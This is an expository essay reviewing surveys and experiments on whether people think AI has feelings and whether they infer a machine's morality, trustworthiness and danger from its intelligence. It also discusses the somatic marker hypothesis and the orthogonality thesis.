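Seven of the ten think there is at least some chance, so a researcher who counts everyone above zero will report 70%. One who counts only the two who think it more likely than not will report 20%. The median answer is 5%. Dreksler and colleagues found something close to this when they asked the public for probabilities. The median was 5%, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the average to 16%.

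Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the table of capacities above, the respondents and the cutoff are the same in every row, yet 25% of the public thought that AI already had perception and awareness, 18% thought it had subjective experience, and 5% thought it had emotions. People may have been thinking of perception in the loose sense in which a camera with good software perceives its surroundings. Pain and love are harder to interpret that loosely. It also matters whether a question is about ChatGPT or about *any* existing AI, since a respondent can say yes to the latter while thinking of a secret laboratory system.

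Because method affects the results so much, researchers can only see change over time by repeating the same questions. The AIMS team did so with 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,169 in the spring of 2023. Between the two surveys, a Google engineer declared the company's chatbot LaMDA sentient, and ChatGPT was released to the public. Anthis and colleagues found that people ascribed significantly more mental capacity to AI in 2023 than in 2021. But in a supplementary survey of 1,099 people that summer, Pauketat and colleagues found that the belief that AI was already sentient was about as common as in 2021.

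The supplement also included questions about 14 mental capacities of language models, and the answers formed three groups. The first combined being rational with being friendly and upholding human values, the second covered having their own motives and goals and seeking power, and the third covered feelings and emotions. This is another sign, from a survey specifically about chatbots, that people think about a machine's reasoning and its feelings separately.

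### What people expect from a machine that feels

Few people think that AI has experience now, but many expect it to in the future. Dreksler and colleagues asked some researchers and members of the public how likely it was that an AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The researchers' median answer was 1% for 2024 and 70% for 2100, while the public's was 5% and 60%. The typical member of the public gave a 25% chance that such an AI would *never* exist, and the typical researcher gave 10%.

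These forecasts also depend on the question. Other respondents named the year when the chance would reach 50%, and the median in both groups was 2050. They couldn't answer "never", which probably pulled the dates forward. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median forecast for sentient AI was only five years away. These figures may not reflect a settled public expectation.

More people thought that AI with experience would be more dangerous than thought it would be able to behave more morally. Among the public, 59% agreed that it would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experience, and 14% disagreed. Researchers leaned the same way but less strongly, with 46% agreeing and 25% disagreeing. There was no consensus on morality. Among the public, 38% agreed that AI with experience would be able to behave more morally towards humanity and 24% disagreed, while 31% of researchers agreed and 34%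 disagreed. The rest were neutral or didn't know. Because the statement used the words "able to", people who agreed may have meant only that such an AI could behave better, not that it would.

Most of the public thought that an AI would need experience to sentence people fairly, but well under half thought that experience would make an AI able to behave more morally. These views are consistent if experience is necessary for good moral judgment but far from sufficient, which is roughly how people think about human judges. The public also held a feeling AI to high standards, with 77% saying that it should be accountable for its actions and 85% that it should have a responsibility to treat all other beings well.

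### When a machine does the work anyway

Anyone who thinks a task requires feelings should expect a machine without them to fail at it. In the May 2024 survey, 31% of the public said that an AI would need subjective experience to pass for a human in an online chat. A year later, Jones and Bergen tested whether AI could pass for a human in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then said which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

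Someone among the 31% could keep their belief by concluding that GPT-4.5 has experience after all. But few Americans seem to think that chatbots do, at least when it comes to pleasure and pain.

She can also decide that chatting never required experience. Requirements may be easiest to drop for tasks with an obvious result, such as writing a hit song or making a fortune. Dropping requirements in this way might also explain why AI researchers set fewer of them than the public, since researchers have watched machines do many things that once seemed to need a mind. But the researchers in the survey also differed from the public in other ways, any of which could account for part of the gap. About 85% were men, most were under 36, and 61% described themselves as not religious at all, compared with 33% of the public.

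A person can also deny that the machine's performance shows real intelligence. One of the researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues wrote that a system that passes a test for intelligence may still not be intelligent, and named awareness, empathy and altruism as key elements of intelligence, but also wondered whether the distinction becomes meaningless at some point. Computer scientists have long complained of a similar habit, the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

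*The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) distinguishes traits that people see as distinctively human, such as having morals or feeling love, from traits they think machines share, such as using logic. In a set of experiments, participants who read about advances in AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human than did participants who read about something else. The experiments assigned the readings at random, so the readings must have caused the difference.

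The participants rated what is essential to being *human*, not to being intelligent, so the experiments don't prove that progress in AI strengthens the belief that intelligence requires feelings. Someone who reads that machines can now reason may stop seeing intelligence as the special human quality and prize love instead, while still accepting that the machine is intelligent. The results therefore fit the possibility that people drop the requirement about as well as the possibility that they insist on it.

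It is easier to deny that a machine has done some tasks than others. Anyone can check whether a song is in the charts. But the survey described a therapist's work as providing emotional support, and a person may feel that support only counts if it comes from someone who cares. On that view, a machine that feels nothing has never done a therapist's job, however much better its clients feel afterwards. The 68% who said that a therapist needs experience probably include some people who hold this view and others who were predicting that a machine would do the job badly. Better machines could change the minds of only the second group.

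How many people resolve this conflict in each way is unknown. The AIMS researchers excluded earlier participants from later waves, so their results can show how overall opinion changed but not how any one person's did. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people which tasks need feelings, wait until machines can do some of those tasks, and then ask again.

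## How people infer good character from intelligence

People who accept that a machine is intelligent may also expect it to be good. Psychologists have tested this inference more directly than the belief that intelligence requires feelings. In British experiments, people who read that an AI was more intelligent rated it as more moral, though usually not as moral as an ordinary person. They also mostly trusted it more, but they didn't reliably think it was less dangerous.

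### What people infer about each other

People judge others mostly on two dimensions, which *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) calls warmth and competence. Warmth concerns a person's intentions and includes friendliness, sincerity and morality. Competence concerns ability and includes intelligence, skill and creativity. Roughly, people use the two to judge whether a stranger wants to harm them and whether he could. Many researchers now treat morality separately from the rest of warmth, because a sociable person can still be dishonest.

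The dimensions are independent in principle, but judgments on one often affect judgments on the other. In the halo effect, a good or bad impression in one respect spreads to unrelated traits, as when people assume that someone likable is also hardworking. The two judgments can also move in opposite directions. People stereotype the rich as cold but capable, and sometimes give an unfriendly person extra credit for ability.

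In *Unethical and Inept?*, Stellar and Willer (2018) studied how learning about someone's morals changes judgments of their competence, in six experiments with 1,567 people. In a pilot study, they asked 98 adults whether private misconduct revealed anything about a man's competence at work. The examples were a waiter who shoplifted, an engineer who neglected an elderly parent and a doctor who cheated on his spouse. For all three, 82% of participants said it revealed nothing.

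Other participants, however, did use information about moral behavior when they judged particular people. In one experiment, 490 students read about three men and rated how good each was at his job from 0 to 10. Men who had stolen, neglected a parent or cheated averaged 4.57, while men who had behaved well in similar situations averaged 7.40 (*d* = 1.83). Failing to pick up a hobby such as swimming or painting lowered ratings much less, to an average of 6.29.

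A halo effect could explain some of this, but Stellar and Willer found signs of a more specific cause. Misconduct lowered ratings of social traits more than less social ones, whereas a halo should affect all good traits about equally. Participants also seemed to see wrongdoing as a sign of low social intelligence, meaning a poor grasp of other people and social rules. When the researchers presented an immoral man as highly socially intelligent, his immorality no longer made him seem less competent.

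These experiments tested how people judge ability from morality, not whether they infer good character from ability. Someone who believes that the two go together could make either inference, but people may not make both equally readily. General intelligence also differs from social intelligence, and a brilliant mathematician may have very little social intelligence.

People also judge machines on warmth and competence. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) found across nine studies that people saw AI systems as warmer when the systems' interests aligned with those of humans, and as more competent when the systems operated without human oversight. People can therefore form an impression of a machine's intentions as well as its abilities, but these findings don't establish whether they infer one from the other.

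### When an AI becomes more intelligent

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether people infer good character from intelligence. They ran nine vignette experiments, including four pilots (A to D), with about 3,900 participants in the United Kingdom. They report registering their plans for all nine in advance, although their supplement is inconsistent about Study 1a.

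In Pilot A, 331 people read one of two accounts of what experts expect from AI. In the optimistic account, experts predicted that AI would soon become "far more intelligent than even the most intelligent human". In the pessimistic one, they predicted that AI would not become smart in the way humans are, and said that chatbots only repeat words without understanding them. Participants then rated how moral AI would be in the near future, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The average rating was 3.20 after the optimistic account and 2.57 after the pessimistic one (*d* = 0.48).

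The optimistic account praised AI in general, so it may have made readers view AI more favorably in every respect. Pilot B had a similar problem. Its 374 participants read about a fictional system called OmegaAI, which either identified a promising vaccine within minutes or gave answers that made no biological sense. They rated the successful version as more moral (3.65 against 2.72, *d* = 0.63). Finding a vaccine is morally good as well as clever, and Myers and Everett acknowledge that this could have affected the ratings. They left beneficial achievements out of the later descriptions.

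In Pilots C and D, participants rated the same AI twice, before and after a machine learning breakthrough made it superintelligent. In Pilot C, the AI began at about the level of ChatGPT, and its average morality rating rose from 3.22 to 3.46 (*d* = 0.22), according to Myers and Everett's supplementary tables. In Pilot D, it began as a basic autonomous agent, and its rating rose from 2.68 to 3.12 (*d* = 0.38). These effects are small, but the increase in intelligence was the only reason in the story for the ratings to rise.

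The two designs have different weaknesses. People who rate an AI twice can easily guess what the researchers are looking for and may answer accordingly. People who read only one description have no second one to compare it with, but the two groups may be imagining quite different machines. The rise in perceived morality appeared in both designs, so neither weakness is likely to explain all of it. The effect sizes are harder to compare, because for the repeated ratings the researchers divided the average change by the standard deviation of the *changes*, not of the ratings.

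### A clever machine and a clever man

To test whether people make this moral inference only about machines or about anyone, Myers and Everett gave some participants the same descriptions of a man called Tom. In Study 1a, 695 people read that experts had found either Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in intelligence, or in morality. Participants rated the intelligent OmegaAI 3.49 for morality and the unintelligent one 2.55 (*d* = 0.76). For Tom, the ratings were 4.85 and 4.25 (*d* = 0.64). The difference between these two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

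In Study 1b, 739 people gave ratings before and after an increase in intelligence. OmegaAI improved through a breakthrough in machine learning, while Tom took a pill that gave him superhuman intelligence. This time the machine's morality rating rose much more, from 2.43 to 3.54 (*d* = 0.78), while Tom's rose from 3.99 to 4.22 (*d* = 0.17).

Myers and Everett suggest that people take basic decency for granted in humans but think that a machine would have to work out right and wrong by reasoning. Consistent with this, participants in Study 1a thought that an unintelligent Tom was nearly as moral as the average person, but that an unintelligent OmegaAI was much less moral. If people think that human morality depends little on intelligence, greater intelligence shouldn't make a person seem much more moral.

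The pill could also explain the difference. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when it came from brain-enhancing technology. This suspicion may have limited Tom's gain to 0.23 points, compared with 0.60 in Study 1a, where he was simply a very intelligent man.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

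When people rate someone as "moral", they may mean that the person has moral competence or moral motivation. Moral competence is knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and being able to justify an action. Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. A skilled con artist has a lot of moral competence, because he knows what his victim will consider decent behavior, but very little moral motivation.

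The distinction matters because more intelligence could plausibly improve an agent's moral competence without making it care about anyone. If people had only moral competence in mind when they called a cleverer AI more moral, their inference would be fairly modest. (Whether intelligence also makes an agent care more is a separate question about the world, not about what people believe.)

In Studies 2a and 2b, Myers and Everett therefore asked three questions about each. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they were, so an agent that was very good at achieving harmful goals would count as very intelligent.

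Participants still expected the more intelligent AI to care more. In Study 2a, 353 people each read one description. They rated the intelligent AI higher than the unintelligent one on both moral competence (4.01 against 2.08, *d* = 1.55) and moral motivation (4.03 against 2.77, *d* = 0.89). In Study 2b, 362 people gave ratings before and after a rise in intelligence. The AI's moral competence rating rose from 2.22 to 4.73, and its moral motivation rating from 2.76 to 4.51. Tom's motivation rating also rose, but by about half as much.

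This is the best evidence that people infer a machine's values from its intelligence, but the measure of motivation covered fairness as well as caring. One of its three questions asked how fair the agent was, including how far it was motivated to be "unbiased and impartial". People tend to think that machines decide by reason rather than feeling, so some participants may have rated a clever AI as impartial without supposing that it cared about anybody. This explanation fits the other two questions less well, since they asked about concern for avoiding harm and motivation to help. The researchers averaged all three, so the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

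Participants may also have ignored the instruction about goals. Most people know AI as something that answers questions and helps with tasks. If participants assumed that OmegaAI's goal was to be useful to people, they would reasonably expect it to be more helpful if it achieved its goals better.

The 365 participants in Study 3 read about the same kind of sudden rise in intelligence and rated directly how it would change the agent's other qualities, using sliders from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). On average, they expected the AI's moral competence to rise by 19 points and its moral motivation by 14. They expected similar increases for Tom, of 19 and 12 points.

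So people will state this belief when asked. In Stellar and Willer's pilot study, by contrast, most people denied that private morals are connected to job competence, but other participants went on to rely on that connection. Yet the 14-point change is modest next to the 43-point rise people expected in the AI's intelligence. Answers also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the AI's motivation, so some participants probably expected little or no change. We can't tell from the averages how many people make the moral inference at all.

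### More moral, but still not very moral

A person can believe that intelligence makes a machine more moral and still consider it not very moral, so the table shows both the change and the level that the AI reached. Ratings are on the 7-point scale except in the last column, where participants compared the more intelligent AI with an average person, from −3 (much less moral) through 0 (equally moral) to 3 (much more moral).

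| Experiment | Less intelligent AI | More intelligent AI | *d* | More intelligent AI compared with an average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A: expert forecasts | 2.57 | 3.20 | 0.48 | −1.16 |
| Pilot B: vaccine research | 2.72 | 3.65 | 0.63 | −0.76 |
| Pilot C: ChatGPT-like AI improves | 3.22 | 3.46 | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Pilot D: autonomous agent improves | 2.68 | 3.12 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Study 1a: low or high intelligence | 2.55 | 3.49 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
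| Study 1b: unintelligent AI improves | 2.43 | 3.54 | 0.78 | −0.54 |
| Study 2a: moral competence | 2.08 | 4.01 | 1.55 | −0.04 |
| Study 2a: moral motivation | 2.77 | 4.03 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Study 2b: moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 1.52 | 0.41 |
| Study 2b: moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 1.07 | 0.35 |

In the six experiments where participants simply rated how moral the AI was, they rated even the more intelligent version below the middle of the scale and less moral than an average person. In Study 2a they rated it equal to the average person, and in Study 2b slightly higher. This is probably because the questions differed. "How moral is it?" may make people think of conscience, whereas questions about predicting bad outcomes or being impartial concern things they can more easily imagine a machine doing.

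Ratings of morality also rise gradually with ratings of intelligence. In five of those six experiments, participants who rated the AI one point higher in intelligence rated it 0.2 to 0.3 points higher in morality, on average. In the vaccine experiment, the difference was about 0.5 points, which suggests that the good deed did have some effect.

The link between intelligence and perceived good character may not hold at very high levels of intelligence. *The silicon service spectrum*, a study of how people perceive chatbots, found that people saw the most warmth in moderately competent chatbots and less in very weak or very capable ones. Myers and Everett compared only two levels of intelligence at a time, so they could have missed this pattern. But participants in Pilot C already considered the AI fairly intelligent, and they still rated it slightly more moral when it was superintelligent.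 The two findings may differ because warmth includes friendliness, and a very capable chatbot can seem honest without seeming friendly.

Other research suggests that the low ratings are partly due to the label "AI". In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 286 US adults read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act such as armed robbery was or wasn't wrong. A university student had written one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the other. Participants didn't know this when they compared the passages, and only seven guessed that a machine might be involved.

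Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on most counts, even though the researchers had picked the best answers from 68 students. On average, they chose GPT-4 over the student as the more intelligent author in about three more pairs than the reverse, and as the more virtuous author in about one more pair. They saw no difference in compassion. The British results were similar, with a large advantage in intelligence, a smaller one in virtue and none in the quality closest to feeling. However, participants were judging moral arguments, so they may have found GPT-4 more virtuous because of what its passages said, not how intelligent they sounded.

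The same people were more doubtful when the questions explicitly mentioned AI. They were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. They didn't rate the passages again after learning who had written them, so the experiment can't show how much knowing the author would have lowered their opinion of the same text.

In three studies with 200 people in total, *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* (Oliveira, Brands and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that participants rated AI as better at judging a person's abilities than at judging how moral someone's behavior was. In the largest study, the averages were 4.97 and 4.22 out of 7. Results were less consistent in a less direct test, where participants read impressions of people and guessed whether an AI had written them. In two studies, participants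 thought an AI was more likely to have written impressions about competence than ones about morality, but in the largest study they thought so only when the behavior was good.

Participants who thought AI was good at judging competence also tended to think it was good at judging morality (a correlation of 0.66), although the group as a whole trusted it less on morality. The pattern was roughly the same in the British experiments. The correlation may arise because some people simply give high ratings to everything. It also concerns only moral competence, since a machine could judge other people's conduct well without having good intentions.

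### More trust without less danger

If people think that cleverer machines are better behaved, they might worry less as AI improves. Myers and Everett's results give this only limited support. The table shows the average ratings of how trustworthy and dangerous the AI was, again from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Trust: less intelligent AI | Trust: more intelligent AI | Danger: less intelligent AI | Danger: more intelligent AI |
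|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 3.26 | 3.80 | 4.05 | 5.08 |
| Pilot B | 3.10 | 4.63 | 4.39 | 4.07 |
| Pilot C | 3.82 | 3.64 | 4.06 | 4.89 |
| Pilot D | 2.96 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 4.81 |
| Study 1a | 2.70 | 4.29 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Study 1b | 2.49 | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Study 2a | 2.51 | 4.48 | 4.60 | 4.49 |
| Study 2b | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 4.31 |

More intelligence made the AI seem clearly more dangerous in Pilots A, C and D (*d* between 0.68 and 0.80) and had no reliable effect in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a. It made the AI seem slightly less dangerous in Pilot B and Study 2b, but the evidence for both decreases is weak. The researchers calculated that the data fit a real change about as well as no change. In Study 3, participants expected a sudden rise in intelligence to make the AI 13 points more dangerous on the slider.

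Trust rose in every experiment except Pilot C, where it fell slightly. Myers and Everett write that it rose in all of them, but their supplementary tables show the decrease. The increases were often large. In Study 2a, participants trusted the intelligent AI almost as much as the intelligent Tom.

People can trust a machine more and also fear it more without contradicting themselves, because "trustworthy" may mean either honest or reliable, as when someone trusts a calculator. An AI that makes up proteins is less reliable than one that finds a vaccine, whatever anyone thinks of its character. Higher trust is therefore weaker evidence of complacency than lower perceived danger would be.

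The danger results may vary partly because the experiments used different baseline AIs. In Studies 1a to 2b, the less intelligent AI was very unintelligent, and participants already rated its danger at 4.4 to 4.7, perhaps because they imagined a system that makes harmful mistakes. Greater intelligence would remove that danger but add the danger of a powerful system, and the two could roughly cancel out. In Pilots C and D, the baseline AI was closer to the chatbots people knew and seemed less dangerous, so there was less danger from mistakes to remove.

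How researchers ask the question also affects the answers. Studies 2b and 3 both described an AI that went from very low intelligence to superintelligence. In Study 2b, participants rated the AI before and after the change, and the perceived danger fell slightly. In Study 3, they said what effect the change would have, and the perceived danger rose, probably because the question drew their attention to the AI's new powers.

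The 2026 theoretical paper *Beyond the Machine* proposes that people may see a very competent AI as domineering and threatening to their status when it acts autonomously, rather than as a tool under their control. Perceived danger rose by almost the same amount in Pilot D, which described an autonomous agent, as in Pilot C, which presented the AI as a language model like ChatGPT, so Pilot D does not clearly support this proposal.

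Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence increases fear of an AI by making it more capable of harm, but also reduces fear by leading people to expect better intentions. Consistent with this, participants in Study 3 who expected a larger rise in moral motivation (caring about doing right) also expected more trust and less danger. Expecting a larger rise in moral competence (knowing right from wrong) wasn't associated with expecting less danger, and among people who expected the same rise in motivation, it was associated with slightly *lower* expected trust.

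These figures suggest that the moral inference reduces people's worry about AI without removing it. Each extra point of expected moral motivation went with 0.36 fewer points of expected danger. If expecting better motives really causes people to expect less danger, the average expected rise of 14 points in the AI's moral motivation would have lowered expected danger by about 5 points, and participants still expected danger to rise by 13. The estimate is shaky because the researchers didn't randomly vary how much moral motivation people expected, and people who are relaxed about AI may give favorable answers to both questions.

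Tom's intelligence had no reliable effect on how dangerous he seemed in Study 1a, and it made him seem more dangerous in the four later studies. Myers and Everett state in parts of their paper that intelligence reduced people's fear of humans, but none of their supplementary tables shows this. Participants apparently expected a more intelligent man to be both morally better and more formidable.

### Is it only a halo?

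The moral inference could be just a halo effect. Anyone who hears something good about an AI may rate it higher on every good quality, including morality. In that case, people wouldn't hold a lay theory about how intelligence and morality are connected.

Myers and Everett argue, with good reason, that a halo effect can't be the whole explanation, partly because the effects of intelligence were uneven. Intelligence raised ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation, which makes sense if people think reasoning helps an agent understand morality. A halo effect should have raised both about equally. It should also have made the intelligent AI seem less dangerous, but participants usually didn't rate it as less dangerous.

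They also make a weaker argument against a halo effect, that learning about an agent's morality changed ratings of its intelligence more than the reverse. For AI, this was clearest in Pilot D, where an increase in morality raised perceived intelligence by 1.58 points and an increase in intelligence raised perceived morality by only 0.44. But the morality story in Pilot D described an AI that had become astoundingly better at considering moral problems and recognizing which actions would avoid harm, which sounds like a gain in intelligence. In Study 1b, which used a different description, the two effects on the AI were about the same size, at 0.99 and 1.11 points. Even a real imbalance wouldn't rule out a halo, because moral information may just make a stronger impression. Stellar and Willer noted that their stories of theft and infidelity were more negative than their stories of failed hobbies.

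A more direct test would have people rate good qualities that have little to do with intelligence or morality. Stellar and Willer did this with 41 positive traits, including frugality. Myers and Everett's measures included no such trait. If participants also expected a more intelligent AI to be more frugal or cheerful, a halo effect would explain much of the result. If they expected it only to be more moral, the case for a real lay theory would be much stronger.

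### Which people and which machines

All participants in the nine experiments lived in the United Kingdom and had signed up to take online surveys. People elsewhere may reason differently, especially where the everyday word for intelligence already implies responsibility or respect. Speakers who use such a word might more readily infer good character from a person's intelligence, but they might also refuse to apply the word to a machine.

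The answers are also a few years old. They were collected in 2023 (Everett, 2026, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*), when ChatGPT was new and few people had seen an AI do a skilled person's work. Participants had to imagine a superintelligent machine from a paragraph of text. People who use today's much more capable systems have seen how a cleverer machine behaves, which could strengthen or weaken the inference.

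Most of the ratings came from single questions, such as how moral, trustworthy or dangerous the agent was, so researchers can't tell whether "dangerous" made people think of a takeover, a criminal using the system or a bad medical answer. People may also interpret the midpoint of a scale differently when rating a man than when rating a machine, so comparing Tom's scores with OmegaAI's is risky. This matters less for the main result, which compares each agent with a more intelligent version of itself.

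Participants may also have been thinking about the people who build AI. They may have assumed that a company able to make a superintelligent system would employ careful engineers, who would test it and train it to behave. Myers and Everett doubt that this explains their results, because the stories attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone and because participants drew the same inference about Tom. But participants could easily have assumed safety work that the stories didn't mention. Tom's case doesn't rule that out, since people may expect a clever man and a clever machine to be good for different reasons. Anyone who reasoned this way was trusting the developers, and would presumably think less of the machine's morals on learning that the developers had skipped the safety work.

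## Whether intelligence really depends on feeling or leads to morality

Participants in the experiments by Myers and Everett expected a cleverer machine to have better motives, and some people think that intelligence requires feeling. Opinion research can't settle whether either belief is true. The best-known evidence that intelligence requires feeling comes from patients with brain damage, and it supports only a weaker claim about human decisions. Whether intelligence leads to morality is mainly a philosophical question, and the dispute is mostly about whether an agent that knows what is right must also care about it.

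### Patients who reasoned well and lived badly

In 1848 a blasting accident drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. He survived with no obvious loss of intellect, but he could no longer hold down a job, made risky financial decisions and fell out with his family. More than a century later, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues in Iowa studied a patient known as Elliot. Because of a brain tumor, he had lost much of the same region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets. Elliot did at least as well as other people on tests of memory, attention and even social knowledge. But he couldn't plan ahead and kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners.

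Elliot and similar patients also had trouble expressing emotions and experiencing feelings. Damasio suspected that this was why they made bad decisions, and he developed the idea into the somatic marker hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, when a healthy person considers an option, the body reacts to it, or the brain simulates the reaction. A sinking feeling marks the option as bad and a pleasant one as good, so the person needs to think carefully only about the promising options. Someone without these markers has to work everything out by logic. Life is usually too uncertain for that, so the person dithers or makes choices that others would dismiss at once.

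Most of the evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards carry a penalty. In one of the $100 decks, ten cards typically win $1,000 in total but include one penalty of $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In one of the $50 decks, ten cards win $500 but include one penalty of $250, for a net gain of $250. Players have to discover for themselves that the $50 decks are better.

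In the Iowa team's first study, 44 healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while six patients with damage to this part of the brain kept preferring the $100 decks. The team then measured how much players sweated just before each choice. Healthy players began to sweat more before picking from a bad deck. The patients didn't, although they did react after winning or losing. In a third study, the researchers stopped the game every ten cards to ask what players thought was happening. Healthy players seemed to sweat more and choose better before they could explain which decks were good. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but still played badly.

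### How well the gambling evidence holds up

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) doubted that the healthy players had been acting on unconscious signals. The Iowa team had asked only broad questions, such as what players knew and felt about the game, and people often leave things out when they answer such questions. Maia and McClelland therefore asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most students could identify a deck that had done well for them so far. They were better at saying which decks were good than at choosing them.

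Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected that this experiment included no patients and did not measure skin response, and argued that emotion can guide a choice whether or not the player is aware of it. This is a fair answer on whether intelligence needs feeling, since a conscious gut feeling is still a feeling. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because players who already know which decks are bad may sweat because of what they know, and the sweating may not help them choose.

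*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reviewed further problems. In an experiment with 96 students, only the best third of players sweated more before choosing a bad deck, yet the middle third also learned to play well. In another experiment, researchers rearranged the decks so that the good ones had the bigger wins and losses, and players sweated more before choosing the good decks. The sweating may therefore reflect how much money is at stake, not a warning to avoid the deck. The patients' behavior has other possible explanations too. For example, the $100 decks do better early in the game, so the patients may find it hard to give up a choice that used to pay.

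Dunn and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis needed more evidence, though they found reasonable support for Damasio's account of the brain regions involved. Later studies have found a small to moderate link between skin responses and good play. According to the review *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, Damasio's defenders reply that none of the criticisms is fatal and that other kinds of data support him. The patients' troubles in everyday life seem better established than his explanation of them.

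Even if Damasio is entirely right, his patients pose a problem for the belief that intelligence requires feeling. They had lost much of their normal emotional response and still did well on tests of intellect. Either intelligence doesn't depend on that response, or the tests miss an important part of intelligence, as someone who counts good judgment about people and money as part of it could reasonably argue. But the patients hadn't lost all feeling, so their cases can't show what a mind with none could do.

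### Why a machine may not need what a brain needs

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. Something true of every human mind may therefore be false of other minds. If Damasio is right, feelings help people choose because there isn't time to examine every option. A machine has the same problem but may solve it differently. A program that plays chess or Go can't follow every possible sequence of moves, so it estimates how promising each position is and concentrates on the best ones. The estimate is only a number, but it does roughly the job that Damasio gives to a gut feeling.

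If the number counts as a primitive feeling, then chess programs have feelings, and the belief that intelligence requires feeling is no longer a reason to deny that a machine is intelligent.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends a closer connection between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, intelligence is never fully separable from values, and stories about brilliant machines with absurd goals are unrealistic. The point about organisms is plausible, since a creature with no preferences would have no reason to learn one thing over another. But it shows only that a learner needs something to aim at. For a machine, this can be the score in a video game, which involves no obvious feeling and no concern for anyone.

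### What the orthogonality thesis does and doesn't rule out

Bostrom's paper is also the source of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want only for what it buys. His best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Better planning would help it make paperclips, just as it would help another AI cure diseases, but would not in itself make it want to cure diseases instead.

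Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

Armstrong (2013), in *General purpose intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because of goals like the desire to be stupid. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't hopelessly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this would have to name a goal that no highly capable agent could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build an agent with that goal.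 Because that is so much to claim, his narrower version is hard to dispute.

The orthogonality thesis is also a weak claim, because it is only about what is possible. A brilliant and ruthless machine may be possible even if most brilliant machines turn out to be decent, just as short people can be excellent basketball players even though taller people tend to be better. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money), says that readers often mistake the thesis for the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. The post suggests that the name may be partly to blame, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents said that the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. However, the question was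 ambiguous, and most respondents to a reworded version chose answers about what is possible.

Bostrom's thesis is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine is *bound* to be good, but not to someone who expects a more intelligent machine to be somewhat better on average, which is closer to what people in the British experiments believed. The forum post lists several ways this could be true. For example, nearly all developers want their systems to be safe for people, and it may be hard to build a machine that can predict social behavior without giving it some sense of social responsibility. Armstrong draws only the modest practical lesson that developers can't count on intelligence to produce good goals and have to work on the goals directly.

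### Could a machine reason its way to morality?

Some philosophers think intelligence and morality are more closely connected than that. Their argument has three steps:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. An agent that knew them would be motivated to act on them.

The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that intelligence leads to morality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a pinprick on Wednesday. This preference seems irrational and not merely odd, and one would expect him to give it up if he thought clearly enough. Similarly, the post argues, a vastly intelligent machine would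 see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Bostrom uses the same example to argue the opposite. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, and planning ability is what would make a machine powerful.

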